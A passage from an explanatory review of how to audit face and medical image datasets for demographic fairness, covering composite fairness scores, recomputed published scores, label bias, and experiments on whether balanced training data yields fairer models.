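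The average overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.897 out of 1, and none of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was significant. The average overlap with the machine's outlines was higher, at 0.973, but 11 of the 63 tests were significant, all of them for age. The gap between the best and worst age groups had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a scale of 100. But because the two models made similar mistakes, scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much, so even a small gap was statistically significant.

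The study had only 76 scans, about 20 of them from Black patients, so finding no significant result against the experts' outlines is weak evidence that the model is fair. The study does show that a verdict on fairness can depend on who or what produced the target labels. Juni and colleagues recommend scoring models against expert labels and reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance.

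Errors in the target labels can also hide a gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the outlines for one group in CelebA. When the share of corrupted outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. Anyone testing a model's fairness therefore needs to check the demographic labels and also compare a sample of each subgroup's target labels with an expert's.

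## Combining the scores into one number, and what an audit of 60 datasets found

An audit of four sensitive attributes produces an inclusivity score and a diversity score for each, along with information about where the labels came from. Mittal and colleagues combine all of it into a composite fairness score:

$$F = \sum_{i} r_i v_i + l$$

The sum runs over sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age, and $l$ is the label score, which depends only on the source of the labels. Each of the five terms can be at most 1, so the maximum total is 5.

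Suppose annotators have labelled a dataset for sex and skin tone but not for ethnicity or age. It has 900 men and 100 women, which gives a score of 0.31 for sex. All six skin types are present with a diversity score of 0.80, so the score for skin tone is 0.80. Ethnicity and age each score 0. The label score for annotators' judgements adds 0.33, bringing the total to 1.44.

For a dataset with only men and women, the maximum is 4.67, because sex can then add at most 2/3.

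### How the audit worked

Mittal and colleagues applied the formula to 52 face datasets and eight chest X-ray datasets. They screened more than 120 face datasets and about 20 X-ray datasets, and dropped any that had fewer than 100 images, that they couldn't obtain, or that the creators had withdrawn. They also report removing face datasets from before 2010, although five of the 52 date from 2006 to 2009.

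The 60 datasets are therefore those that a researcher could still get, not a random sample. For example, they don't include MS-Celeb-1M, a well-known face dataset that its creators withdrew.

The 60 datasets scored an average of 0.96 out of 5. The X-ray datasets averaged 1.34 and the face datasets 0.90. The face average includes nine datasets that scored 0, and the other 43 averaged 1.09. Mittal and colleagues' averages match their tables, but they write that 91% of the datasets scored 2 or less, while in the tables 56 of the 60 did, or 93%.

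These are some of the scores, with the attributes for which each dataset has labels:

| Dataset | Labelled attributes | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | sex, ethnicity, age | 2.71 |
| FairFace | sex, ethnicity, age | 2.54 |
| MORPH | sex, ethnicity, age | 2.20 |
| IJB-C | sex, skin tone, age | 2.13 |
| SCFace | sex, ethnicity, age | 1.83 |
| Casual Conversations | sex, skin tone, age | 1.56 |
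| Racial Faces in the Wild | sex, ethnicity | 1.50 |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | sex, skin tone | 1.33 |
| MAAD-Face | sex, ethnicity, age | 0.90 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | sex, ethnicity | 0.67 |
| VGGFace2 | none | 0 |

The first four are the only ones of the 60 that scored above 2.

### Missing labels and missing people

Because unlabelled attributes add nothing to the score, the same photographs can get very different scores depending only on their labels. VGGFace2 has 3.3 million photographs and no demographic labels, so it scores 0. MAAD-Face, which consists of labels that other researchers later added to those photographs, scores 0.90.

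None of the 60 datasets has labels for both ethnicity and skin tone. With three labelled attributes and only two sexes, a dataset could have scored at most 3.67. The X-ray datasets, which have labels only for sex and age, could have scored at most 2.67. The average of 0.96 is low, but slightly less so when compared with these limits than with 5.

The number of labelled attributes also explains much of the ranking. The 19 face datasets with three labelled attributes averaged 1.42, and the other 33 averaged 0.61. Labelling the skin tones in FairFace could raise its score by up to one point, even with no new photographs.

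Mittal and colleagues observe that many datasets whose creators claim a focus on fairness score poorly, and give DiveFace, which scored 1.66, as an example. DiveFace has equal numbers of men and women and of three broad ethnic groups, so it is as balanced as its categories allow. Its score is low because it has no labels for age or skin tone and covers only three of the nine ethnic groups on the list. That is a fair criticism of how much anyone can learn from DiveFace's labels, but it isn't evidence that the dataset contains few older people, since nobody has counted them.

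### How much the label score counts

Self-reported labels add 1 to the total, as much as a perfectly balanced attribute does. For example, suppose two datasets have labels only for sex. One has 1,000 men, who all reported their own sex. The other has 500 men and 500 women, labelled by annotators. If we set the diversity score for a single subgroup to 0, the all-male dataset scores 0 + 1 = 1, and the balanced one scores 0.667 + 0.33 = 0.997.

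Something like this probably happened in the audit. SCFace, a set of surveillance camera images, shows only White people, yet it scored higher than Racial Faces in the Wild, which its creators built to reduce racial skew, as Bahiru and colleagues note. SCFace has age labels, which Racial Faces in the Wild lacks, and it probably also got the full point for self-reported labels. If its label score had been only 0.33, its people would have had to cover at least nine of the ten age bands in nearly equal numbers to get the score it did, which is unlikely for a group of volunteers.

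The label score may have decided first place. Mittal and colleagues don't publish the separate terms, but we can work out limits for them. UTKFace has two sexes and five ethnic categories, so those attributes can add at most 0.667 and 0.556, and age can add at most 1. These maximums sum to 2.22, and the published total is 2.71, so the label score must be at least 0.48. That rules out 0.33 and makes 0.67, the score for classifier-generated labels, the most likely value. FairFace's labels came mainly from paid annotators, so its label score should be 0.33.

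If so, the two datasets compare like this:

| Weight of the label score | UTKFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, as published | 2.71 | 2.54 |
| Half weight | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Left out | 2.04 | 2.21 |

On this reading, UTKFace scores higher only because the formula counts a classifier's guess twice as much as an annotator's, and there is little evidence for that rule. FairFace is the better choice of the two for balanced contents, and it also covers seven of the nine ethnic groups.

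Giving all four attributes the same weight also changes rankings. For an app that examines skin, a gap in skin tone matters far more than one in ethnicity. A good balance of ages can also make up for a complete lack of dark-skinned people in the sum. The weights ought to depend on the intended use, but then two auditors considering different uses will give the same dataset different totals, which makes the number much less useful for comparing datasets.

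### Checking the published scores

It is possible to recompute a few of the scores from the datasets' known make-up.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is the set of politicians' photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru used to test commercial programs. Of the people in it, 44.6% are female and 46.4% have darker skin. Its creators reported skin tone in two groups, lighter and darker. Counting these as two of the six Fitzpatrick types gives 0.33 for skin tone. Sex adds 0.66 and annotators' labels add 0.33, for a total of 1.32. This is close to the published 1.3274, which suggests that Mittal and colleagues counted only two types. With all six, the score could have been as high as 1.99, so how creators group their labels can affect the score more than whom they photograph.

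The calculated total for DiveFace also nearly matches the audit's. The dataset has equal numbers of two sexes and three ethnic groups, which gives 0.667 + 0.333, and adding a label score of 0.67 makes 1.67, compared with 1.66 in the audit.

The published score for Balanced Faces in the Wild, 0.6667, is lower than the dataset's makeup implies. According to *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022), the dataset contains 20,000 images of 800 people, drawn from VGGFace2 and balanced over two sexes and four ethnic groups: White, Black, Asian and Indian. Sex should add 2/3 and ethnicity 4/9, for a total of 1.11, and annotators' labels should raise that to 1.44. The published score equals the contribution from sex alone, as if ethnicity and the label score had been left out.

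The published total score for CMU Multi-PIE, a collection of faces in varied poses and lighting, is 0.2463, which the formula can't produce. The audit lists labels for both ethnicity and sex in this dataset, and even the least trusted source of labels is worth 0.33.

The score of 1.56 for Casual Conversations is also puzzling. The dataset's mix of self-reported and apparent labels should give a label score of about 0.67, which leaves 0.89 for sex, age and skin tone together. An equal mix of the sexes would account for 0.67 of that, leaving 0.22 for age and skin tone. Skin tone alone should have added more than 0.22 unless nearly everyone had the same skin type, which would be very strange for a dataset whose participants were recruited to be diverse.

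| Dataset | Recomputed score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| DiveFace | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | 1.44 | 0.67 |
| CMU Multi-PIE | at least 0.33 | 0.25 |

These discrepancies remain unexplained. The published scores come from the preprint, which carries a notice that it lacks any corrections made after submission, so the journal's figures may differ. The journal abstract from Mittal and colleagues also gives a total of 60 datasets but includes no scores. Errors in a handful of rows wouldn't change the general finding that most of these datasets have few labels or skewed contents. But an auditor should recompute any single dataset's score before relying on it, which would be easier if the separate terms were public.

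### The ranking with privacy and compliance included

In the audit, Mittal and colleagues divide the composite fairness score, a privacy score and a compliance score by their maximums and average the three results. The privacy score starts at 6 and loses a point for each of six types of revealing annotation, such as names, locations or sensitive attributes. The compliance score gives one point each for approval by an ethics board or similar body, for consent, and for a way for people to have their data corrected or removed.

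Casual Conversations scores highest on this average, with 0.71, mostly because it is the only dataset with full marks for compliance. A dataset of faces from India comes second with 0.571, despite a fairness score of only 1.06, just ahead of UTKFace with 0.569. LAOFIW, a face dataset with a fairness score of 0, gets 0.50, and FairFace gets 0.45.

In practice, the three scores don't have equal influence. No dataset gets more than 2.71 of the 5 points for fairness, so fairness adds at most 0.18 to the average, while compliance can add 0.33. The labels that raise a dataset's fairness score can also lower its privacy score.

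Besides their caveats about balance and duplicate images, Mittal and colleagues note that their method covers only datasets about people. They call their recommendations a "north star", a standard that current technology may not be able to fully meet.

### Later scorecards

In a later study of gender classifiers, Bahiru and colleagues reported inclusivity and their own version of diversity as two separate numbers, without a label score or a total. UTKFace and FairFace again ranked highest among the existing datasets they audited.

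Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, propose a scorecard for a dataset's documentation that doesn't use the inclusivity and diversity scores at all. A dataset's owner answers questions in five areas, each answer earns 1, 0 or −1, and the average for each area gets a colour: red below 0.39, yellow up to 0.79 and green above that. There is no overall total. They tried it on four datasets, including Labeled Faces in the Wild and a set of American records on reoffending:

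| Area | Labeled Faces in the Wild | Reoffending records |
|---|---|---|
| Data dictionary | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collection process | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Composition | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Motivation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preprocessing | 0.80 | −1.00 |

Both datasets average 0.35 across the five areas. But the face dataset has no data dictionary (a list explaining what each field means), while the other has an excellent one but almost no information about how its creators processed the data, so the average wouldn't help someone who had to fix either dataset.

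The scorecard cannot replace an audit of representation. Labeled Faces in the Wild scores 0.77 for composition even though more than three-quarters of it is male, because none of the twelve composition questions is about how evenly the records are spread across groups. On one of these questions, a dataset loses a point if it identifies subpopulations and gains a point if there are none to identify. The same demographic labels could therefore raise a dataset's score under one scheme and lower it under the other.

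*Data Subcard* (Bahiru, Ordonez and Kakadiaris, 2025) presents a related template, a one-page report for medical data in tables. The report gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for privacy, fairness, quality and protection, each with a remark and a suggestion for improvement. The fairness assessment covers each group's share of the records and how often each group has each outcome. In a heart disease dataset, for instance, women were concentrated among the people without the disease. Inclusivity and diversity scores would not detect this pattern, which is an example of stereotypical bias.

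### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that people will use it. Someone choosing among 60 datasets won't read 60 tables, and a ranking at least gives them a place to start. A total is also harder to cherry-pick, because creators who publish eight scores can advertise the highest, while anyone can compare a total of 0.67 with the totals of other datasets.

A total can also encourage creators to document their data. An unlabelled attribute scores 0, so omitting its labels can't raise the total. If the scores were instead averaged over only the labelled attributes, creators could raise the average by omitting labels for low-scoring attributes. For example, a dataset that scores 0.67 for sex and 0.20 for ethnicity averages 0.43, but deleting the ethnicity labels would raise the average to 0.67.

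But the score sometimes puts pressure on the wrong people, because creators who left out ethnicity to protect participants get the same 0 as those who never thought about it. The quickest way to raise the total is to have a classifier label the missing attributes.

A profile, which gives a separate result for each attribute, seems better than a single score for most purposes. It lets readers apply their own weights and shows whether a low score reflects missing labels, missing groups or an uneven spread. It can also keep pressure on dataset creators to document their data, if the auditor separately reports how many attributes have usable labels. A result such as "three of four attributes labelled" is easy to compare across datasets, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a measure of balance.

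Sometimes a funder or buyer will insist on a ranking anyway. The auditor can limit it to datasets with labels for the same attributes, fix the weights before computing any scores, and show how the order changes under a few other reasonable weights. Two datasets should share a rank if they swap places when the label score's weight is halved, as UTKFace and FairFace nearly do.

### A model one-page report

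The report below is for an invented dataset. It gives the counts and the scores, so readers can recompute the scores or regroup the categories.

**Example Faces, version 1.2**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | 10,000 photographs, one per person |
| Intended use | training a face-unlock feature for adults in one country |
| Subgroup list | fixed before the count; shown in the next table |
| Target shares | the country's adult population for age; 49.5% men, 49.5% women and 1% other for sex |
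| Minimum per subgroup | 100 people; the scores leave out smaller groups |
| Attributes with usable labels | three of four |
| Sex and age labels | self-reported; not checked against documents |
| Skin tone labels | apparent, from five annotators in different regions, on the Monk scale |
| Check of skin tone labels | colour meter readings for 400 participants: the labels identified 84% of people with tones 7 to 10 and wrongly added 1% of the others |

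| Attribute | People in each subgroup | No label | Inclusivity | Diversity | Effective number of groups | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | men 5,600; women 4,200; other 20 | 180 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.98 of 3 | 0.08 |
| Age | 18-30: 4,000; 31-40: 2,800; 41-50: 1,700; 51-60: 900; 61-70: 450; 71-100: 150 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 4.24 of 6 | 0.32 |
| Skin tone | tones 1-3: 6,100; tones 4-6: 2,700; tones 7-10: 900 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 2.38 of 3 | no target available |
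| Ethnicity | not recorded | 10,000 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Findings:

- People over 60 make up 6% of the dataset and 30% of the target population. This is the largest gap.
- Only 35 people over 60 have skin tones 7 to 10, which is below the minimum. The dataset also has too few people in the "other" category for sex.
- After correction for label errors, about 10% of the people with a skin tone label have tones 7 to 10, with an interval of roughly 8% to 12%. This doesn't include the 300 people whose skin tone the annotators couldn't judge.
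- The report gives no composite score, because ethnicity has no labels.
- The audit didn't test any model. Before release, the developer should measure error rates by age and skin tone, and should recruit more people over 60, especially those with darker skin.

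## Whether better scores lead to fairer models

Mittal and colleagues assume that a balanced dataset is the fairest. If so, a model trained on a higher-scoring dataset should have smaller performance gaps between groups. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of model on datasets with different mixes of people. This isolates the effect of the mix only if the datasets are the same size and the researchers test every model on the same cases. Several of the experiments below fail one of these conditions.

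### The BalancedFace experiment

Bahiru and colleagues ran the most direct test. They scored five face datasets for inclusivity and for diversity (the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest). They then trained one gender classifier on each of the two best datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and a third on BalancedFace, which they built from those two and other public collections to raise both scores. All three classifiers used the same network, already trained on everyday photographs and kept fixed, with a new final part trained to tell men from women.

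The true positive rate here is the percentage of women, or of men, whom the model classifies correctly:

| Group | Women: UTKFace | Women: FairFace | Women: BalancedFace | Men: UTKFace | Men: FairFace | Men: BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Black | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| East Asian | 88.2 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
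| Indian | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 89.0 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Highest minus lowest | 33.2 | 19.5 | 8.9 | 27.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

From FairFace to BalancedFace, the gap for women fell by more than half, from 19.5 points to 8.9. Two-thirds of that reduction came from better results for Black women, and the rest came from worse results for East Asian women, whom the models recognised best. The rate for White women also fell slightly. For men, the gap shrank by only 1.4 points. The reduction of "over 50%" that Bahiru and colleagues report therefore applies only to women.

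The results by age are less favourable. Across the four age groups with figures for all three models, the gap for men was 30.7 points with BalancedFace, 36.0 with FairFace and 28.5 with UTKFace. The BalancedFace model recognised 63% of women in their sixties, compared with 68% for the UTKFace model.

Comparing UTKFace and FairFace is also a small test of whether the composite fairness score predicts model fairness. Mittal and colleagues gave UTKFace the higher total, but the UTKFace model had much larger racial gaps and smaller age gaps than the FairFace model, so a single total could not rank the two datasets correctly for both race and age.

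The main weakness is that Bahiru and colleagues seem to have tested each model on images from its own dataset, which they split into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Their table has no figures for infants or people over 70 under UTKFace and FairFace, but it would if they had tested all three models on a common set that included those ages. The gap could therefore be smaller because BalancedFace contains easier photographs of Black women, not because its model is better. Running all three models on an outside dataset would be a much stronger test.

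The paper is also inconsistent. The text says that UTKFace and FairFace lack Southeast Asians, but the table gives rates for Southeast Asians under both. FairFace does have that category, according to *Fairness Without Labels* (2025). The methods section describes extra training that penalises gaps between groups, and the conclusion attributes the improvement to it, but the account of the experiment describes ordinary training. If only the BalancedFace model received the extra training, the improvement may be due to that training rather than the data.

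Taken together, this is weak evidence that balancing helped Black women, and weaker evidence about anyone else.

### Face recognition with different mixes of people

Face recognition models predict whether two photographs show the same person. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained face recognition models on 89 mixes of people labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. They tested every model on the same 6,000 pairs of photographs per group and measured bias as the variance in a model's accuracy across the four groups, which is 0 if the accuracies are equal.

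| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 30% Caucasian, others equal | 71.9 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 11.4 |

With slightly more African faces, the variance fell by more than a third and average accuracy stayed the same, although the diversity score fell from 1 to 0.995. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that balanced training data can help but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for balanced results.

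Some of this improvement is probably luck. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the equal mix, including the one with extra Caucasian faces. Adding examples of the group a model already recognises best seems unlikely to make it fairer, so the equal mix's variance was probably high by chance. The average variance of the 22 nearby mixes, 11.4, is a better baseline. The mix with extra African faces still has a lower variance than this baseline, but the difference is smaller.

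*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* disputes the conclusion on different grounds. Models trained on data balanced by its continuous estimates of ethnicity, described earlier, did better than models trained on data with equal numbers per ethnic label. If that is right, balance is a reasonable aim, but counting how many people have each label is a poor way to measure it.

Leaving a group out altogether has a much clearer effect. *Frequency Matters* (2025) trained one model on the full balanced dataset that Gwilliam and colleagues had drawn on, and others on versions with one ethnic group removed. Without African faces, accuracy on African pairs fell from 92.9% to 80.3%. Removing a group usually increased the measured bias as well. The exception was removing Caucasian faces, which reduced the bias only because the model became much worse at recognising Caucasian people, so an auditor who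 looked only at the gap between groups would mistake the change for progress.

The most recent evidence supports balancing datasets. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large, demographically balanced collection of computer-generated faces. A model trained on it had the lowest racial error ratio on four of five benchmarks. This ratio compares the worst-served group with the best-served, so 1 means equal treatment. The model's ratio averaged 1.10, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on Vec2Face, another source of generated faces.

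However, the SynthFaces model was less accurate overall, which alone can bring the ratio closer to 1. Error rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 2, while 11% and 12% give 1.09, even though the gap is one percentage point in both cases. The two collections presumably also differ in ways other than demographics.

### How many examples each group needs

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) varied the shares of two groups in five datasets while keeping the number of training records fixed. Two of the datasets contained images, and the others contained book reviews, records of online students and census answers. In the image datasets, the average error rose sharply when one group was nearly absent. For photographs of skin lesions, this happened when people aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the training data. In the middle of the range, the average error hardly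 changed, but each group's error could change considerably.

They describe the error for a group $g$ with a formula:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training records from the group and $n is the total number. The first term shrinks as the group's records increase, at a rate set by $p$. The second shrinks as records are added from any group. The last, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data there is.

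When groups differ only in size, the formula gives a target between population shares and equal shares. Suppose there are two such groups, and the smaller makes up 10% of the population. For a fixed number of records, the population's average error is lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to its population share raised to the power $1/(p+1)$. If $p$ is 0.5, close to the values that Rolf and colleagues estimated for one of their image datasets, the smaller group should get 19% of the records, and the dataset's diversity score is 0.70. The score would be 0.47 if the dataset matched the population and 1 if the groups had equal shares.

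The formula isn't reliable enough to give an auditor exact targets. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the best split between genres for a larger collection. When that collection had 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0 to 82% across ten random pilot samples.

### When the mix of groups matters

Adding more of a group's data sometimes helps that group a great deal and sometimes not at all. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and a set of coloured digits. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then retrained its last layer on 11 mixes of the same size, in which one subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%.

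When a subgroup's share of the training data rose from none to all, accuracy on that subgroup changed by an average of 0 to 14 percentage points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had seen any during retraining. The skin model's accuracy on images from one source was almost 10 points lower if it had seen none from that source.

Three common explanations did not reliably predict these differences: a subgroup's rarity in the first round of training, the model's poor performance on it, and its unusual mix of answers.

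Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how far apart the subgroups are in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it turns images into. If the embeddings of ill men and ill women overlap, what the model learns from the men also applies to the women, so adding more images of women helps little. The model has to learn about each group separately when their embeddings are far apart.

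With the coloured digits, the model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that, and a model retrained only on red digits did just as well on green ones. But when a model had seen only high digits, its accuracy on low digits dropped sharply, because it had no examples showing which low digits are even.

To measure separation, they use the total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of embeddings have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They compare the subgroups separately within each answer, such as ill men with ill women. They prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and two models differ only in the mix used to retrain the last layer, then

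$$|\text{change in a subgroup's accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, a subgroup's accuracy can change by at most five points. If the distance is instead 0.17, as it is between high and low digits, the limit is 35 points, which rules out very little, so the guarantee is useful only when the groups are very close.

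The experimental evidence is stronger. Across subgroups, separation correlated with the effect of the training mix, at between 0.60 and 0.95 when two large radiology models were retrained. Balancing the X-rays by imaging view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race barely changed it.

But a model retrained on "0% women" had already been trained on data from women in the first round, so its results don't show what happens when a group is missing from the start. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, they found the same pattern, with effects up to ten times as large. They also warn that their categories were coarse, so the split between smaller ethnic groups might matter even if the split between White and non-White patients doesn't.

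### When the subgroup is linked to the answer

The expression dataset described at the start has 500 women and 500 men, so its diversity score for sex is 1, but 400 of its 500 happy faces are women's. Cramér's V, the measure of association introduced earlier, detects this link between sex and expression.

The calculation compares the actual counts with the counts that would be expected if subgroup and answer were unrelated. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, give the formula as

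$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 / n}{\min(|G|-1,\ |Y|-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{g}\sum_{y} \frac{(n_{gy} - n_g n_y / n)^2}{n_g n_y / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $n_g$ the number in subgroup $g$, $n_y$ the number with answer $y$, and $n_{gy}$ the number with both. $|G|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of subgroups and answers.

| | Happy | Not happy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 100 | 500 |
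| Men | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The expected count in every cell is 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 250, and every actual count differs from it by 150. Each cell therefore adds 150² / 250 = 90, and $\chi^2$ is 360. With two subgroups and two answers, the divisor is 1, so $V = \sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. $V$ would be 0 if half the happy faces were women's, and 1 if all of them were.

AffectNet, a large collection of facial expressions from the web, has this problem in a milder form. A gender classifier labels 50.5% of its faces as female, so its diversity score is almost exactly 1. But women make up 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones, and V is 0.19.

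Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used AffectNet to compare the effects of under-representation and association. They took a subset with equal numbers of women and men for each of seven expressions, then drew training datasets of about 117,000 images each from it. In one series of datasets, they varied the share of women equally across all expressions, and in the other they varied it for one expression and kept the rest balanced. They tested all the models on the same images and averaged the results over three runs.

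Three of their datasets show how badly the diversity score can predict the outcome. The scores and the last two values of V below follow from the published counts:

| Training data | Diversity score for gender | Cramér's V | Largest gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0 | 0 | angry: 24 points lower for women |
| No women among the angry faces | 0.997 | 0.24 | angry: 44 points lower for women |
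| No women among the neutral faces | 0.94 | 0.47 | neutral: 69 points lower for women |

The model trained only on men was reasonably good at recognizing women's expressions. Its true positive rate, averaged over the seven expressions, was just 6 points lower for women than for men. Adding women with every expression except anger to the training data almost doubled the gap for angry faces. This is probably because the second model could learn that women are never angry, while the first had no examples of women to learn that from.

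A follow-up study, *Biased Heritage*, extended this to race and to cases where two expressions were skewed in opposite directions. It trained 198 models and compared measures of dataset bias with seven measures of model bias. Cramér's V correlated at 0.53 or higher with all seven. The measures based on overall shares, including the formula used for the diversity score, had correlations below 0.15 in absolute value.

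The experimental design explains part of that contrast. Two of the three experiments changed the association but kept the overall shares fairly even, so the shares could predict little. In the experiment that changed only the shares, distance from equal shares correlated at 0.83 with one measure of model bias.

The diversity formula still did poorly there because of the extreme cases. When White people were missing, the other four groups were equal in size, so the dataset looked perfectly even. Without those cases, the formula's correlation with the same measure was about 0.7. Multiplying by inclusivity should reduce this problem, since the missing group would lower the score.

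These results come from one dataset, and a classifier assigned its demographic labels. Men and women also smile in much the same way, so a model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. This is less true of recognising individuals, as the fall in accuracy on African faces showed, so an auditor can't assume that under-representation is harmless for every task.

### Hidden associations

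Reducing V to 0 doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied models that name the objects or activities in a photograph. They trained a second program to guess the pictured person's gender from the first model's output, and called the accuracy of its guesses leakage. They compared this with the leakage from the correct labels, after adding enough random errors to those labels to match the first model's accuracy. The difference measures how much the model exaggerates the link between the labels and gender.

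They removed photographs until men and women appeared equally often with each activity and about equally often with each object. The second program could then guess gender from the correct labels little better than chance. But the model's exaggeration didn't shrink. It went from 9.9 to 10.4 percentage points for objects and from 20.5 to 21.6 for activities.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used other, unlabelled features. For example, children might often appear in photographs of cooking. If children also appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, a model that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women, even if half the cooks are men.

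Two features of the experiment make the result less conclusive. Balancing cut the object dataset from 22,826 photographs to 6,156, and the models became much less accurate. The second program also received detailed numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no answers from the correct labels, so the model's scores gave it more information. Still, an auditor can calculate V only for features that somebody has labelled, and a photograph contains many others.

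### Hospitals and scanners

Two tests of diversity from 2026 used medical data. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained models to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

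| Training data | Images | Ill patients' images | AUC for men | AUC for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 86,460 | 306 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 0.759 | 0.771 |

The model trained only on men did best for both sexes, although its training data had the lowest possible diversity for sex. Across five training datasets, including two with images from a single scanner, diversity of age, sex, scanner and type of view had no consistent relationship with the AUC.

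The men-only data had nearly twice as many positive cases as the women-only data, which may explain why the model trained on it did better than the one trained on women only. But it had fewer positive cases than the full dataset, so the number of cases can't explain why the men-only model did better than both others. Chance might explain it, because the test data had only 27 positive images from women and 50 from men. Including women brought no visible benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that leaving them out improves a model.

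A radiology resident told Sourget and colleagues that the main source of diversity in X-rays is the scanner. The hospital used two scanners, and 0.63% of images from the first showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% from the second. A model can learn to treat the look of the first scanner's images as a sign of illness. The model trained on images from both scanners gave unusually low probabilities of illness to the three ill patients in the test data whose images came from the second.

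Cramér's V would give an auditor little warning here, because it is only 0.05 for scanner and diagnosis even though the condition was more than seven times as common in images from one scanner. V stays small when one outcome is very rare, so for rare diseases an auditor should also report the rate in each subgroup.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested a common remedy, adding records from elsewhere, in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They used intensive care data from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 from another hospital, and tested the model on 400 patients from the first. Raising an ethnic group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relation to the model's accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding patients from any other hospital improved accuracy for White and Black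 patients but reduced it for those recorded as "Other".

With 400 test patients, a group that makes up 10% has 40 people, and one extra mistake changes its accuracy by 2.5 points, so small effects would be hard to detect. Tan and colleagues did find that accuracy was lower where the share of patients predicted to have the outcome was further from the share who had it. But this is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts an outcome for 30% of a group when only 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group.

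Adding data can also make a model worse overall. In the skin lesion data used by Rolf and colleagues, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its lesions were benign. Leaving that study out of training raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

An auditor needs to check that each group's records resemble the people the model will be used on. If a hospital in Lagos buys a model trained on equal numbers of Black and White patients from Boston, it can't be sure the model will work for its own patients. They may be ill in different ways and at different rates, and the hospital may use different scanners.

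### Image quality, wrong answers and unequal difficulty

A diversity score based on a head count doesn't reflect image quality. A dataset of 500 well-lit photographs of White women and 500 underexposed photographs of Black women could get a perfect score. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) notes that demographic balance in training data doesn't seem to be an effective way to equalise accuracy. It instead selects photographs of Caucasian and African American women with similar face brightness and checks how this affects the accuracy gap.

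Gwilliam and colleagues found another difference in quality. Asian and Indian faces filled more of the image in their training data than in the test data, while African and Caucasian faces were about the same size in both. This may explain why a model trained only on Asian faces judged fewer Asian pairs correctly (71.8%) than a model trained only on African faces (75.0%). They note that face size can't fully explain their results.

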